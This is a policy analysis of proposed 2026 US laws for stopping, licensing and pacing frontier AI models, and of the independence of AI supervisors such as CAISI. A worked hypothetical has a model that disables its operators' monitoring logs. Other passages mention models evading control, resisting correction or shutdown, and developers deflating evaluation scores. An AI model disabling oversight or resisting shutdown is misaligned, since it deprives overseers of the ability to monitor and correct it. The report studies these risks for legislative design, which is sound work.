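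The bill is meant to prevent another improvised intervention by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still restrict a model on other grounds, such as keeping technology away from foreign rivals. To close that gap, a drafter could forbid using export controls to withdraw a model from American customers.

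The version that Trahan revised in November also gives the government a power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act would require a judge's approval to block a model. Politico published the draft on 16 October, after the company had shown it to congressional offices. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

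The draft angered many people who had regarded Anthropic as an ally. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. There is a good case for the last claim, because the government would lose the improvised tools it used in June and get in return a power with a high standard of proof. The FRONTIER Act also removes other ways to stop a model, but it lets the Secretary act the same day without a judge.

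Bullock was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*). He added that a person who takes safety seriously might still want to weaken those two powers, because they are the ones a president who disliked a particular company could most easily abuse. Anthropic has reason to fear this, since the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models four months later. Mowshowitz reads the same facts more harshly, concluding that the company fears enforcement against itself more than a lack of enforcement against everyone.

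In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas from the company's June framework into legal language and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He said the aim was to let Commerce ask a court, with the support of an independent evaluator's assessment, to stop a model that has "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". He also promised to clarify that states could regulate a developer's capacity to shut down its models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise the text.

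Cimino's description is broader than the test in the leaked draft, because a model can have dangerous capabilities and poor safeguards long before anyone could call a disaster imminent. If Anthropic wants the power Cimino described, it could replace "imminent" with his phrase and keep the judge.

Requiring a judge's order does not have to cause much delay, because federal courts can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases. Expertise is the larger difficulty, because a judge with no technical staff would have to choose between the views of the Commerce Department's experts and those of the developer's experts, who know the model far better.

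### Shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, under rules that the Department of Homeland Security would have to write within 90 days of enactment. After a reportable incident, the department could order a slowdown or shutdown once it had consulted Commerce and intelligence officials. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, twice the maximum under the FRONTIER Act.

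According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would cover a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and a company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The revenue test is a serious flaw. A model has earned nothing on the day of its release, so the bill would not cover it during its first months on the market, when people know least about how it behaves in ordinary use. A company that replaced its models every few months might never have one that qualified. Measuring the company's revenue instead of the model's would fix this.

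The basic idea has support in both parties. Ted Lieu, the bill's Democratic sponsor, wants it passed before this Congress ends in January. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

### One flawed model under each regime

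Suppose a large developer has a new model that it already uses for its own research and plans to release next month. An evaluator finds that in about one in 200 long tasks, when the work is going badly, the model switches off the logs its operators use to monitor it. Nobody has been hurt, but the evaluator thinks a disaster that kills more than 50 people becomes realistic in a year or two, once customers have connected the model to hospitals and power grids.

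| Regime | Could the government stop the release? | Could it stop internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| Informal system since June 2026 | Yes, through pressure or export controls | Not directly |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, by withholding approval | Not by withholding approval for release |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, if the model fails the standards | Yes, on the same ground |
| American AI Security Act | Only if the review finds a listed danger | No |
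| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Depends on the meaning of "imminent" | Depends on the meaning of "imminent" |
| AEGIS Act (leaked draft) | Probably not | Probably not |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | No |
| Charter framework | Yes, if the system counts as high-risk | Possibly, through an inspector's order |

The FRONTIER Act's definitions leave the answer uncertain. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of mass casualties or damage, and an imminent one as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The Secretary could argue that this model's risk is foreseeable today and therefore present, even if the harm is a year away. The developer would answer that "imminent" then adds nothing, since every catastrophic risk that exists is present. Both readings are plausible, so the bill could create either an emergency power or a general power to suspend risky models, and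 its sponsors should say which they intend.

Now suppose the developer releases the model and, eight months later, copies of it start disabling the logs at several hospitals. The case that the danger is imminent is much stronger. Commerce could issue a provisional order that day under the FRONTIER Act, or go to a judge under Anthropic's draft. The Kill Switch Act might still not apply, because the model had no revenue in the previous year. But by then hospitals depend on the model, and switching it off could hurt patients. A law that requires imminent danger therefore also needs to allow restrictions short of shutdown, such as suspending the model's access to certain systems, which the FRONTIER Act does.

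### Wrongful blocking and missed danger

Any power to stop models will sometimes stop safe ones and miss dangerous ones. How cautious officials should be depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, A the loss that blocking it would avert if it is, and D the cost of blocking it if it is safe. Blocking is worthwhile when

p × A > (1 − p) × D

which is the same as p > D / (A + D).

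In a hypothetical example, one model in 100 is dangerous, and a regulator's tests catch nine in ten dangerous models but wrongly flag one in ten safe ones. Among 1,000 models, the tests would flag 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 99 of the 990 safe ones. The regulator would therefore block 108 models, about 92% of them by mistake.

If a regulator blocks models that each have an 8.3% chance of being dangerous, about 11 in 12 of the blocked models will turn out to have been safe. That record would look terrible in a congressional hearing, but blocking them may be the right policy. If blocking a safe model costs $5 billion and a dangerous model would do $500 billion of damage, blocking is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above about 1%, so each of these blocks is justified when the regulator makes it.

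The result changes if blocking averts less harm. Suppose a foreign rival will soon release a model with the same flaw, so that blocking this one prevents only a tenth of the damage, or $50 billion. The threshold rises to 9.1%, and blocking is no longer worthwhile. Much of the dispute between supporters of licensing and people who worry about China is in effect about the size of A, the harm that blocking averts. Supporters think a block allows time to fix the flaw, while opponents think the world will get the dangerous capability anyway.

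Shorter orders need less evidence because they cost less. A 20-day suspension that costs $1 billion and gives the developer enough time to fix the problem is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above about 2%, even if it would avert only $50 billion in damage. This supports the FRONTIER Act's two stages, which let officials act briefly on a preliminary judgement and require a fuller finding to continue. But the July text does not specify how probable a disaster must be, so two Secretaries could apply the same words to very different levels of risk.

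### The case for and against licensing

The best argument for licensing is that the developer must show that its model is safe, and gets no approval if it reveals little. Under an emergency power, the government must show that the model is dangerous, although the developer holds most of the information. Licensing also applies before customers depend on a model. Waiting for a disaster before acting is a poor plan, because by then the systems might be able to resist correction.

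Opponents of licensing can answer that nobody can currently show that a frontier model is aligned. A law that demanded such proof would in effect ban frontier models, and if officials accepted less, they might approve models based on guesswork. Aviation regulators can certify an aircraft because engineers know how aircraft fail, and AI evaluators do not yet have comparable knowledge. This objection is right about alignment but weaker for control, because a licence could depend on control checks that an inspector can repeat, such as a test of the shutdown procedure.

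Delay matters more for AI than for most products. If a model stays competitive for about four months, a 30-day review takes up about a quarter of that time. The review also postpones the model's benefits, including help with fixing the security flaws that worry officials. Stratfor warned in June that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals win in foreign markets.

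A deadline helps, but the drafter must also decide what happens if the government misses it. Under the Gottheimer and Lawler bill, the developer may then release the model, so a Congress that disliked the law could disable it by cutting the agency's budget. If a missed deadline counted as a refusal instead, an understaffed agency would block every model it had no time to review. A reasonable compromise is to let the developer proceed when the deadline passes unless the agency persuades a judge that it needs a fixed extension.

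**Political abuse** is the objection that the events of 2026 have strengthened most. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that prefers voluntary testing, fears that officials would block models to extract political concessions, for example by asking a developer to explain "why your model disagrees with federal policy". Approval is especially open to this abuse because an official can punish a company by doing nothing, which leaves no order to challenge. A hostile Secretary could also use an emergency order to suspend a company's main product in the week of its stock market listing, then let the order lapse before a court could review it. The bill prevents the Secretary from repeating the order on the same facts, but one order might do enough damage.

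The lack of a law does not prevent favouritism, however. The administration restricted Anthropic's models and pressed OpenAI to limit a release without any licensing statute, and it has kept its framework secret. A statute that required published criteria, written reasons and quick access to a judge would leave officials less room for favouritism than they have now. For the FRONTIER Act, quick access would mean letting a court review a provisional order within about a week while the order stays in force.

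**Entrenchment** of large companies depends on how a licensing rule is written. Any licence favours companies that can afford lawyers and long reviews, and critics suspected OpenAI's Sam Altman of seeking that advantage when he proposed licensing to a Senate committee in May 2023. OpenAI now wants the government to test models without approving or blocking them. A rule that covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would burden few companies, and those have billions of dollars to spend.

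The risk of entrenching incumbents is greater with Jayapal's charters. A start-up whose valuation passed $1 billion would need an act of Congress to stay in business, and its established rivals could lobby against it. Jayapal would offset this by forcing AI companies to give up other lines of business, which would hurt the largest firms most. The current informal system may entrench incumbents more than a public licence would, because a newcomer can't read the standard it has to meet and may not know whom to ask. Companies that the government accepts as trusted partners also get the best models before their competitors.

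## Limiting the pace of development

A power to block dangerous models is useful only if someone recognises them in time. This gets harder once AI systems help build their successors, because a model that passes every test can still speed up work on its successor, leaving evaluators less time to study the successor. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says that safety work takes time at every stage of development, even if AI systems do most of it.

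Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Under the FRONTIER Act, independent verification organizations would report every six months, so a developer working at that speed could train three models between reports. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, go further and argue that judging models case by case is bound to fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become.

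Testing slows development if a model must pass before its developer may use it internally. But the pace then depends on how quickly evaluators work, not on whether anyone has learned to control the next model.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The best public evidence on AI-assisted research comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and Anthropic's spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

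METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, that index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

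METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of it to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On that estimate, progress without AI would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Employees said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by as much.

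METR said its estimate of a doubling could be too high, because the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also be too low if some growth rates have risen again recently. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the study.

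Anthropic redacted key evidence from the public report, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A regulator would need the full figures to enforce a limit on pace. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

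Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company meets if it either observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A legal threshold could use the same two tests. The test of expected acceleration would give earlier warning but rely on the developer's forecast. Outsiders could check observed acceleration, but they might learn of it too late.

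### Whether a coding agent counts as recursive self-improvement

Several proposals would restrict recursive self-improvement, but they define it differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, which has not happened yet. OpenAI uses the term for AI development accelerated by AI, and by that definition it saw "early signs" in its systems in June, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The two companies could therefore be describing the same facts.

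In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, the technology writer Ben Lorica raises the hardest case, which is whether it counts if a coding agent improves a training pipeline (Lorica, 2026). For example, an engineer might ask an agent to rewrite the software that feeds data into a training run, then approve the result, and the next model might take less time to train.

| Proposed meaning | Does this case count? |
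|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI develops its successor with full autonomy | No, because a person chose the task and approved the result |
| OpenAI: AI accelerates AI development | Yes |
| Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill: AI improves itself and modifies its objectives without human input | No |
| Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed's framework: AI systems themselves design more capable AI systems | Unclear, because the agent improved the process but did not design the model |

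Khanna's definition comes from Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, and El-Sayed's from Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

A ban using the broad meaning would outlaw ordinary work at the leading labs. Anthropic's leadership estimates that Claude writes more than 90% of the company's code, counting scripts and experiments, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. A developer could easily evade a ban using the narrow meaning by automating everything except a final click by an employee.

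Lorica distinguishes a bounded improvement from one that improves the process of making further improvements. A software fix that makes research 20% faster is a single gain, but if each new model makes research another 20% faster, research is about 2.5 times as fast after five models. The coding agent is hard to classify because a faster pipeline also produces the next model sooner, and that model may be better at engineering.

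A drafter can avoid much of this difficulty by regulating what an inspector can observe, such as which model did the work, who chose the experiments and who judged the results. The coding agent would then count as AI-assisted research, which the developer must record. The law could restrict the work more tightly as people handed over more of those decisions to AI.

### Amodei's proposals of September and November

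In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He also wanted outside evaluators to work in the labs, and warned that recursive self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports.

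President Trump dismissed the calls and described the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax". Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the labs to police themselves without forming a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's campaign. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Amodei should not be running Anthropic if he believed frontier AI could end humanity. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5.5. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, explained that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing".

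In the second part, published on 30 November, Amodei turned the appeal into an outline for legislation. Frontier developers would have to:

- assess the risks before training a powerful model or using it internally
- disclose serious incidents
- submit models to government or licensed outside testers, with a government power to block unsafe ones
- give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's
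- wait 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps develop a more advanced one, with a qualified agency able to extend the wait
- meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum that states can exceed and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. He still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

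Anthropic has applied some of this to itself. It bars a new frontier model from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Critics noticed that its October stock market filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect the model from theft. The two explanations are compatible, but it is hard to tell how much of the delay Anthropic would have needed anyway.

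The plan drew criticism from opposite sides. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the waiting periods were "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had not said how to control the regulator, and that large labs would write the rules to suit themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI liked the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for them, since the one federal bill it had promoted, the leaked AEGIS Act, included none of them.

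### A waiting period

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Its effect depends on how quickly a developer builds models. If each model takes T days to build, and all work on the next one stops for W days, the developer spends W/(T + W) of its time waiting. This is the number of days lost in a year:

| Time to build each model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
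|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 13 | 52 | 72 |
| 180 days | 26 | 91 | 122 |
| 90 days | 49 | 146 | 183 |
| 30 days | 116 | 243 | 274 |

Requiring developers to pause after each model would slow development only slightly while models take a year to build, but much more as automation shortens that time. If the pause were a full stop of 90 days, a developer could never produce more than about four models a year, however fast its AI worked.

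Amodei's rule would be weaker than this, because it restricts only the new model and lets older ones continue the research. If the new model makes research s times as fast as its predecessor did, a wait of W days delays the developer by W × (1 − 1/s) days per model. With research 25% faster, a 90-day wait causes a delay of 18 days, or about 33 days a year for a developer that needs 180 days per model. If research were four times as fast, the delay would be about 68 days per model, so the rule becomes stricter as AI contributes more. But Yoon's objection is right to the extent that the rule would not limit a developer to four models a year, because an older model might finish the next one before the wait ended.

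To enforce the rule, an inspector needs to know when training ended, whether the model is powerful enough for the rule to apply, and which models the developer's researchers are using. Evaluators inside the company could use computer logs to check the last of these, but outsiders would have almost no way to notice a violation.

A developer could technically comply with the waiting period but evade its purpose by making several small improvements, none of which counts as a powerful new model. It could also begin the wait with an early version and keep training it, or label capability research as safety work. Or it could use the new model's answers to train an older one, which would then do the research. A drafter could close most of these gaps by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, restarting the wait after substantial further training, and treating a model trained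 on the new one's outputs as new.

Other proposals would require three to nine months of public use before a model could do internal research. Lorica doubts this would help, because ordinary customers do not give a model access to a lab's training systems and so may never encounter the relevant risks. A wait is more useful if evaluators spend it testing the model on the research it will do.

### Limits on growth, inputs and automation

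The SAFE AI Act, the bipartisan discussion draft from early December, is the first bill to address pace directly, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". CAISI could also require them to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill sets no fixed limits itself, so CAISI could choose not to use these powers.

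**Capability growth** matters most, but nobody can yet measure it well enough for a court. If CAISI had limited Anthropic to twice its earlier rate of progress, METR's estimate of 1.9 would suggest that the company complied, but the confidence interval runs up to 2.8, so it may well have broken the limit. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that some ways of drawing the trend make more frequent releases look like faster progress. A developer could also lower its measured growth by choosing tests on which its models improve slowly, or by putting little effort into getting good scores, so CAISI would have to choose the tests and run them itself.

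**Inputs** are easier to count. Limiting the growth of training compute, the most obvious input, might not have prevented the recent acceleration, since METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. A better target would be the computing power a developer uses to run AI agents for research. METR saw figures on agent spending at Anthropic, so developers can produce them. Companies could evade this limit by moving the work to a contractor or an affiliate, so the rule should cover research done on the developer's behalf.

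Human oversight can easily become a formality. An engineer who approves 400 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Anthropic's developers produce about eight times as much code as they did before coding agents, so if they spend the same time reading code, each line gets about an eighth of the attention. A rule that counts approvals would not detect this, but an evaluator could slip flawed changes into the queue in a safe test environment and see how many the reviewers catch.

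Most of the bill's duties would start only 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks that by then it will more likely than not be possible to tell an AI system to make a better version of itself. If the pace of AI development doubled, 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would cover some of the gap. Developers could also start keeping records of AI research immediately, while CAISI works out the limits.

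A veto could delay the bill further. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin notes that Trump opposes pacing, and that Congress would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives in January.

### A pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models.

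To enforce a pause, inspectors could look for large training runs in data centres' power use and computing records, and employees could report violations. It would be much harder to detect researchers improving algorithms on a few machines, ready for a large run when the pause ended. A company could also describe continued training as maintenance of an existing model. Drafters would therefore have to decide whether the pause covers research or only training above a certain size.

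Politicians could also manipulate the end date. Congress could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the agency, and a president who opposed the pause could end it by opening a small office, issuing weak rules and declaring the conditions met. Khanna's plan has a similar weakness, because his temporary ban on recursive AI would last until the government had created proper guardrails.

Conditions are easier to judge when a developer can meet them by fixing a particular problem. Wiblin suggests that Congress could make companies protect their models from theft by the Chinese government before training more powerful ones. OpenAI took a similar approach in September. After a network error gave an internal model limited internet access, the company paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards.

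### A ban on superintelligence

The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines superintelligence in two ways. One covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

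The first definition may already cover models on sale, since it does not specify how many tasks are enough or which humans to compare the models with. The second comes closer to describing the danger, but no evaluator could safely test it in full. Crowell & Moring's description of the bill lists other criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. Current models have already done the first two, so the ban would apply today if any one criterion were enough. If a system had to meet all of them, a developer could avoid the ban by making its model easy to shut down, and keep increasing its other abilities.

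A developer might also divide a system into several specialised models, none of which would fall under the ban on its own. Only someone with access to the lab could tell that they worked together. Abilities can also appear unexpectedly, so a company might not discover that it had built a banned system until it had finished. A ban therefore needs a lower threshold at which developers must stop and let the agency inspect the system, which makes it partly a licensing system.

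Sanders argues that AI development should stop rather than slow down, just as a driver heading for a cliff should brake rather than ease off the accelerator. This is right if nobody can learn to control superintelligence, because slowing down would then only postpone the disaster. Amodei believes that developers can build superintelligence safely and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer thought so. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain why he believes this, or why Anthropic would find out in time if he were wrong.

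### Whether rivals would catch up

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. In September Mozilla put the gap between the leading closed American models and their open-weight competitors, many of them Chinese, at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. If a 90-day wait delayed American labs by 122 days a year and Chinese labs not at all, a four-month lead would disappear in about a year. If it delayed American labs by only 33 days a year, the lead would last more than three and a half years. Chinese competition is therefore a serious objection to a full stop but a much weaker one to Amodei's rule.

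Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically", as the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

Supporters can answer that catching up is easier than overtaking, since a follower can copy what the leader has shown to work. Amodei also backs three bills on export controls, which would slow China by other means. A lead is also of little use if a rival can steal the model, so spending six weeks on security could protect more of the lead than it gives up. Mowshowitz thinks America has more room to slow down than Amodei admits. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it, because the answer would show whether Amodei objects to the pause itself or only to pausing without a treaty.

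American labs are usually only a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose its whole lead. This is the best argument for making the wait a legal duty. But Anthropic's internal rule applies only to models that advance the frontier, and a law written that way would hold back the leader while the second-placed lab kept going. It would be fairer to apply the law to every model that reaches a fixed level of capability. This would also ease the suspicion that the labs want rules that protect them from cheaper competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the labs' safety concerns are genuine but their commercial position is vulnerable.

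### What a slowdown would cost

Slower development also postpones medical advances, cheaper services and better defences against hackers. Suppose, using invented figures, that each day of delay costs society $2 billion in benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A rule that delays progress by 33 days a year would then cost $66 billion a year, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly probability of catastrophe by at least 0.66 percentage points. A rule that causes 122 days of delay would have to lower it by about 2.4 points. People who put the total risk well below 1% will reject even the milder rule, however well designed they think it is.

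The instruments differ, however, in how much benefit they give up each day. Under a waiting rule, a developer could sell its new model to hospitals and software companies from the first day, as long as the model did not help build its successor. A pause would leave existing models in use but stop developers from building better ones. A ban on superintelligence would give up some benefits permanently, so its supporters have to believe either that people could never control such a system or that less capable AI can provide most of what they want from it.

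## Building a supervisory body that can do its job

Incident reports, stop orders and waiting periods are useful only if someone in government can understand the evidence and act on it. If lawmakers give this work to a weak office, the public may wrongly believe that advanced AI is being supervised.

A supervisor is independent if it can reach a conclusion that the industry or the government dislikes, and see it through. Anyone can test a real or proposed body by asking five questions:

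1. Who appoints the head, and who can dismiss them?
2. Where does the money come from, and who can cut it off?
3. Can the body hire and keep experts?
4. What can it demand to see?
5. Can it act on what it finds?

### Regulatory capture and political direction

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. This can happen, usually without bribery, when the regulator's staff rely on companies for information, hope to work for them later, or hand them tasks the agency cannot afford to do itself.

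The Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei wants an AI regulator to resemble, delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new software pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. A House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software, and that the agency's managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging.

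The US Federal Aviation Administration had public funding, a head with a five-year term and the power to ground any aircraft. But it depended on Boeing for much of its knowledge of the 737 MAX, so it did not use that power in time. A body supervising AI would be even more tempted to delegate work to the companies it oversees, because so few experts work outside them.

Political direction is the opposite failure, in which politicians steer a supervisor's findings or decisions for reasons unrelated to risk. Elected leaders should set a regulator's goals and budget, but they should not suppress individual findings or use the regulator to punish a particular company. Capture and political direction can occur together, since a government that wants its industry to win may be lenient with most companies and harsh with one it dislikes.

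Congress has traditionally protected regulators by giving their heads fixed terms and limiting the grounds for dismissal. Drafters can no longer rely on this, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let the president remove protected members of several commissions while they challenged their dismissals in court. A new law should also include safeguards that do not depend on one person keeping their job, such as a duty to publish findings and a legal right to see evidence.

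### Six bodies compared

Four of the bodies in this table exist. The other two are a proposed industry-funded regulator, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Body | Who picks the head | Money | Experts | Access | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Commerce Secretary, though the White House has intervened | Congress, $10 million a year | Skilled but few | What developers agree to show | None |
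| AI Security Institute (UK) | Science ministry | Government, about $80 million a year | More than three times CAISI's staff | What developers agree to show | None |
| AI Office (EU) | European Commission | EU budget | On EU pay scales | Can demand documents and evaluate models | Through the Commission, which can restrict models and impose fines |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | President | No budget announced | Four leaders, all with other government jobs | No powers announced | Coordinates agencies |
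| FINRA-style regulator | Undecided | Probably the industry | Could pay market salaries | Voluntary at first | Its review could become a condition of release |
| Under Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Fees for registration only | No special hiring authority | IVOs' unredacted reports | Writes rules and licenses IVOs, but cannot fine developers or stop models |

### CAISI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Congress has never passed a law establishing it, so an administration can rename, move or close it at will.

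In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the director of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over as acting head. Officials could reasonably worry about a former Anthropic employee judging Anthropic's models, but they could have kept Burns out of those reviews.

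CAISI's staff test models, but nobody in government or industry has to listen to them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how little they mattered in June, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. CAISI appears to have tested the model days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. But the decision came out of a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. That month the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

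The White House has since brought the centre closer. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked officials to report informally to one of its offices, and that critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought the change could bring the centre more prominence and money. They have a point, since distance from the White House did not give CAISI any influence in June. But influence gained this way would last only as long as the president's advisers welcomed the findings, and the public could not tell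 which findings they had ignored unless CAISI resumed publishing.

### Budgets beside developers' spending

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a federal technology fund brought its 2026 total to about $15 million. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act starts at $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months. A company at that threshold would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI, or the equivalent of CAISI's annual appropriation about every 26 hours.

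| Body or proposal | Annual funding | Share of that company's AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, regular appropriation | $10 million | 0.3% |
| CAISI under H.R. 9363, a bill to establish it in law | $20 million | 0.6% |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | 2.4% |
| CAISI under the June draft of federal AI legislation | $100 million | 3% |

A supervisor does not need to match developers' budgets, because testing a model costs far less than training one. CAISI can also draw on colleagues at NIST. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the spending package for 2026 reserved at least $55 million for NIST's existing work on measuring AI.

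Hiring is the tighter constraint. Suppose, using invented figures, that each expert costs $400,000 a year including overheads and that computing takes a third of the budget. An annual budget of $10 million would then pay for about 17 experts, and $100 million for about 167. Seventeen people could test a few models a year, but they could not also write regulations, read incident reports and license assessors.

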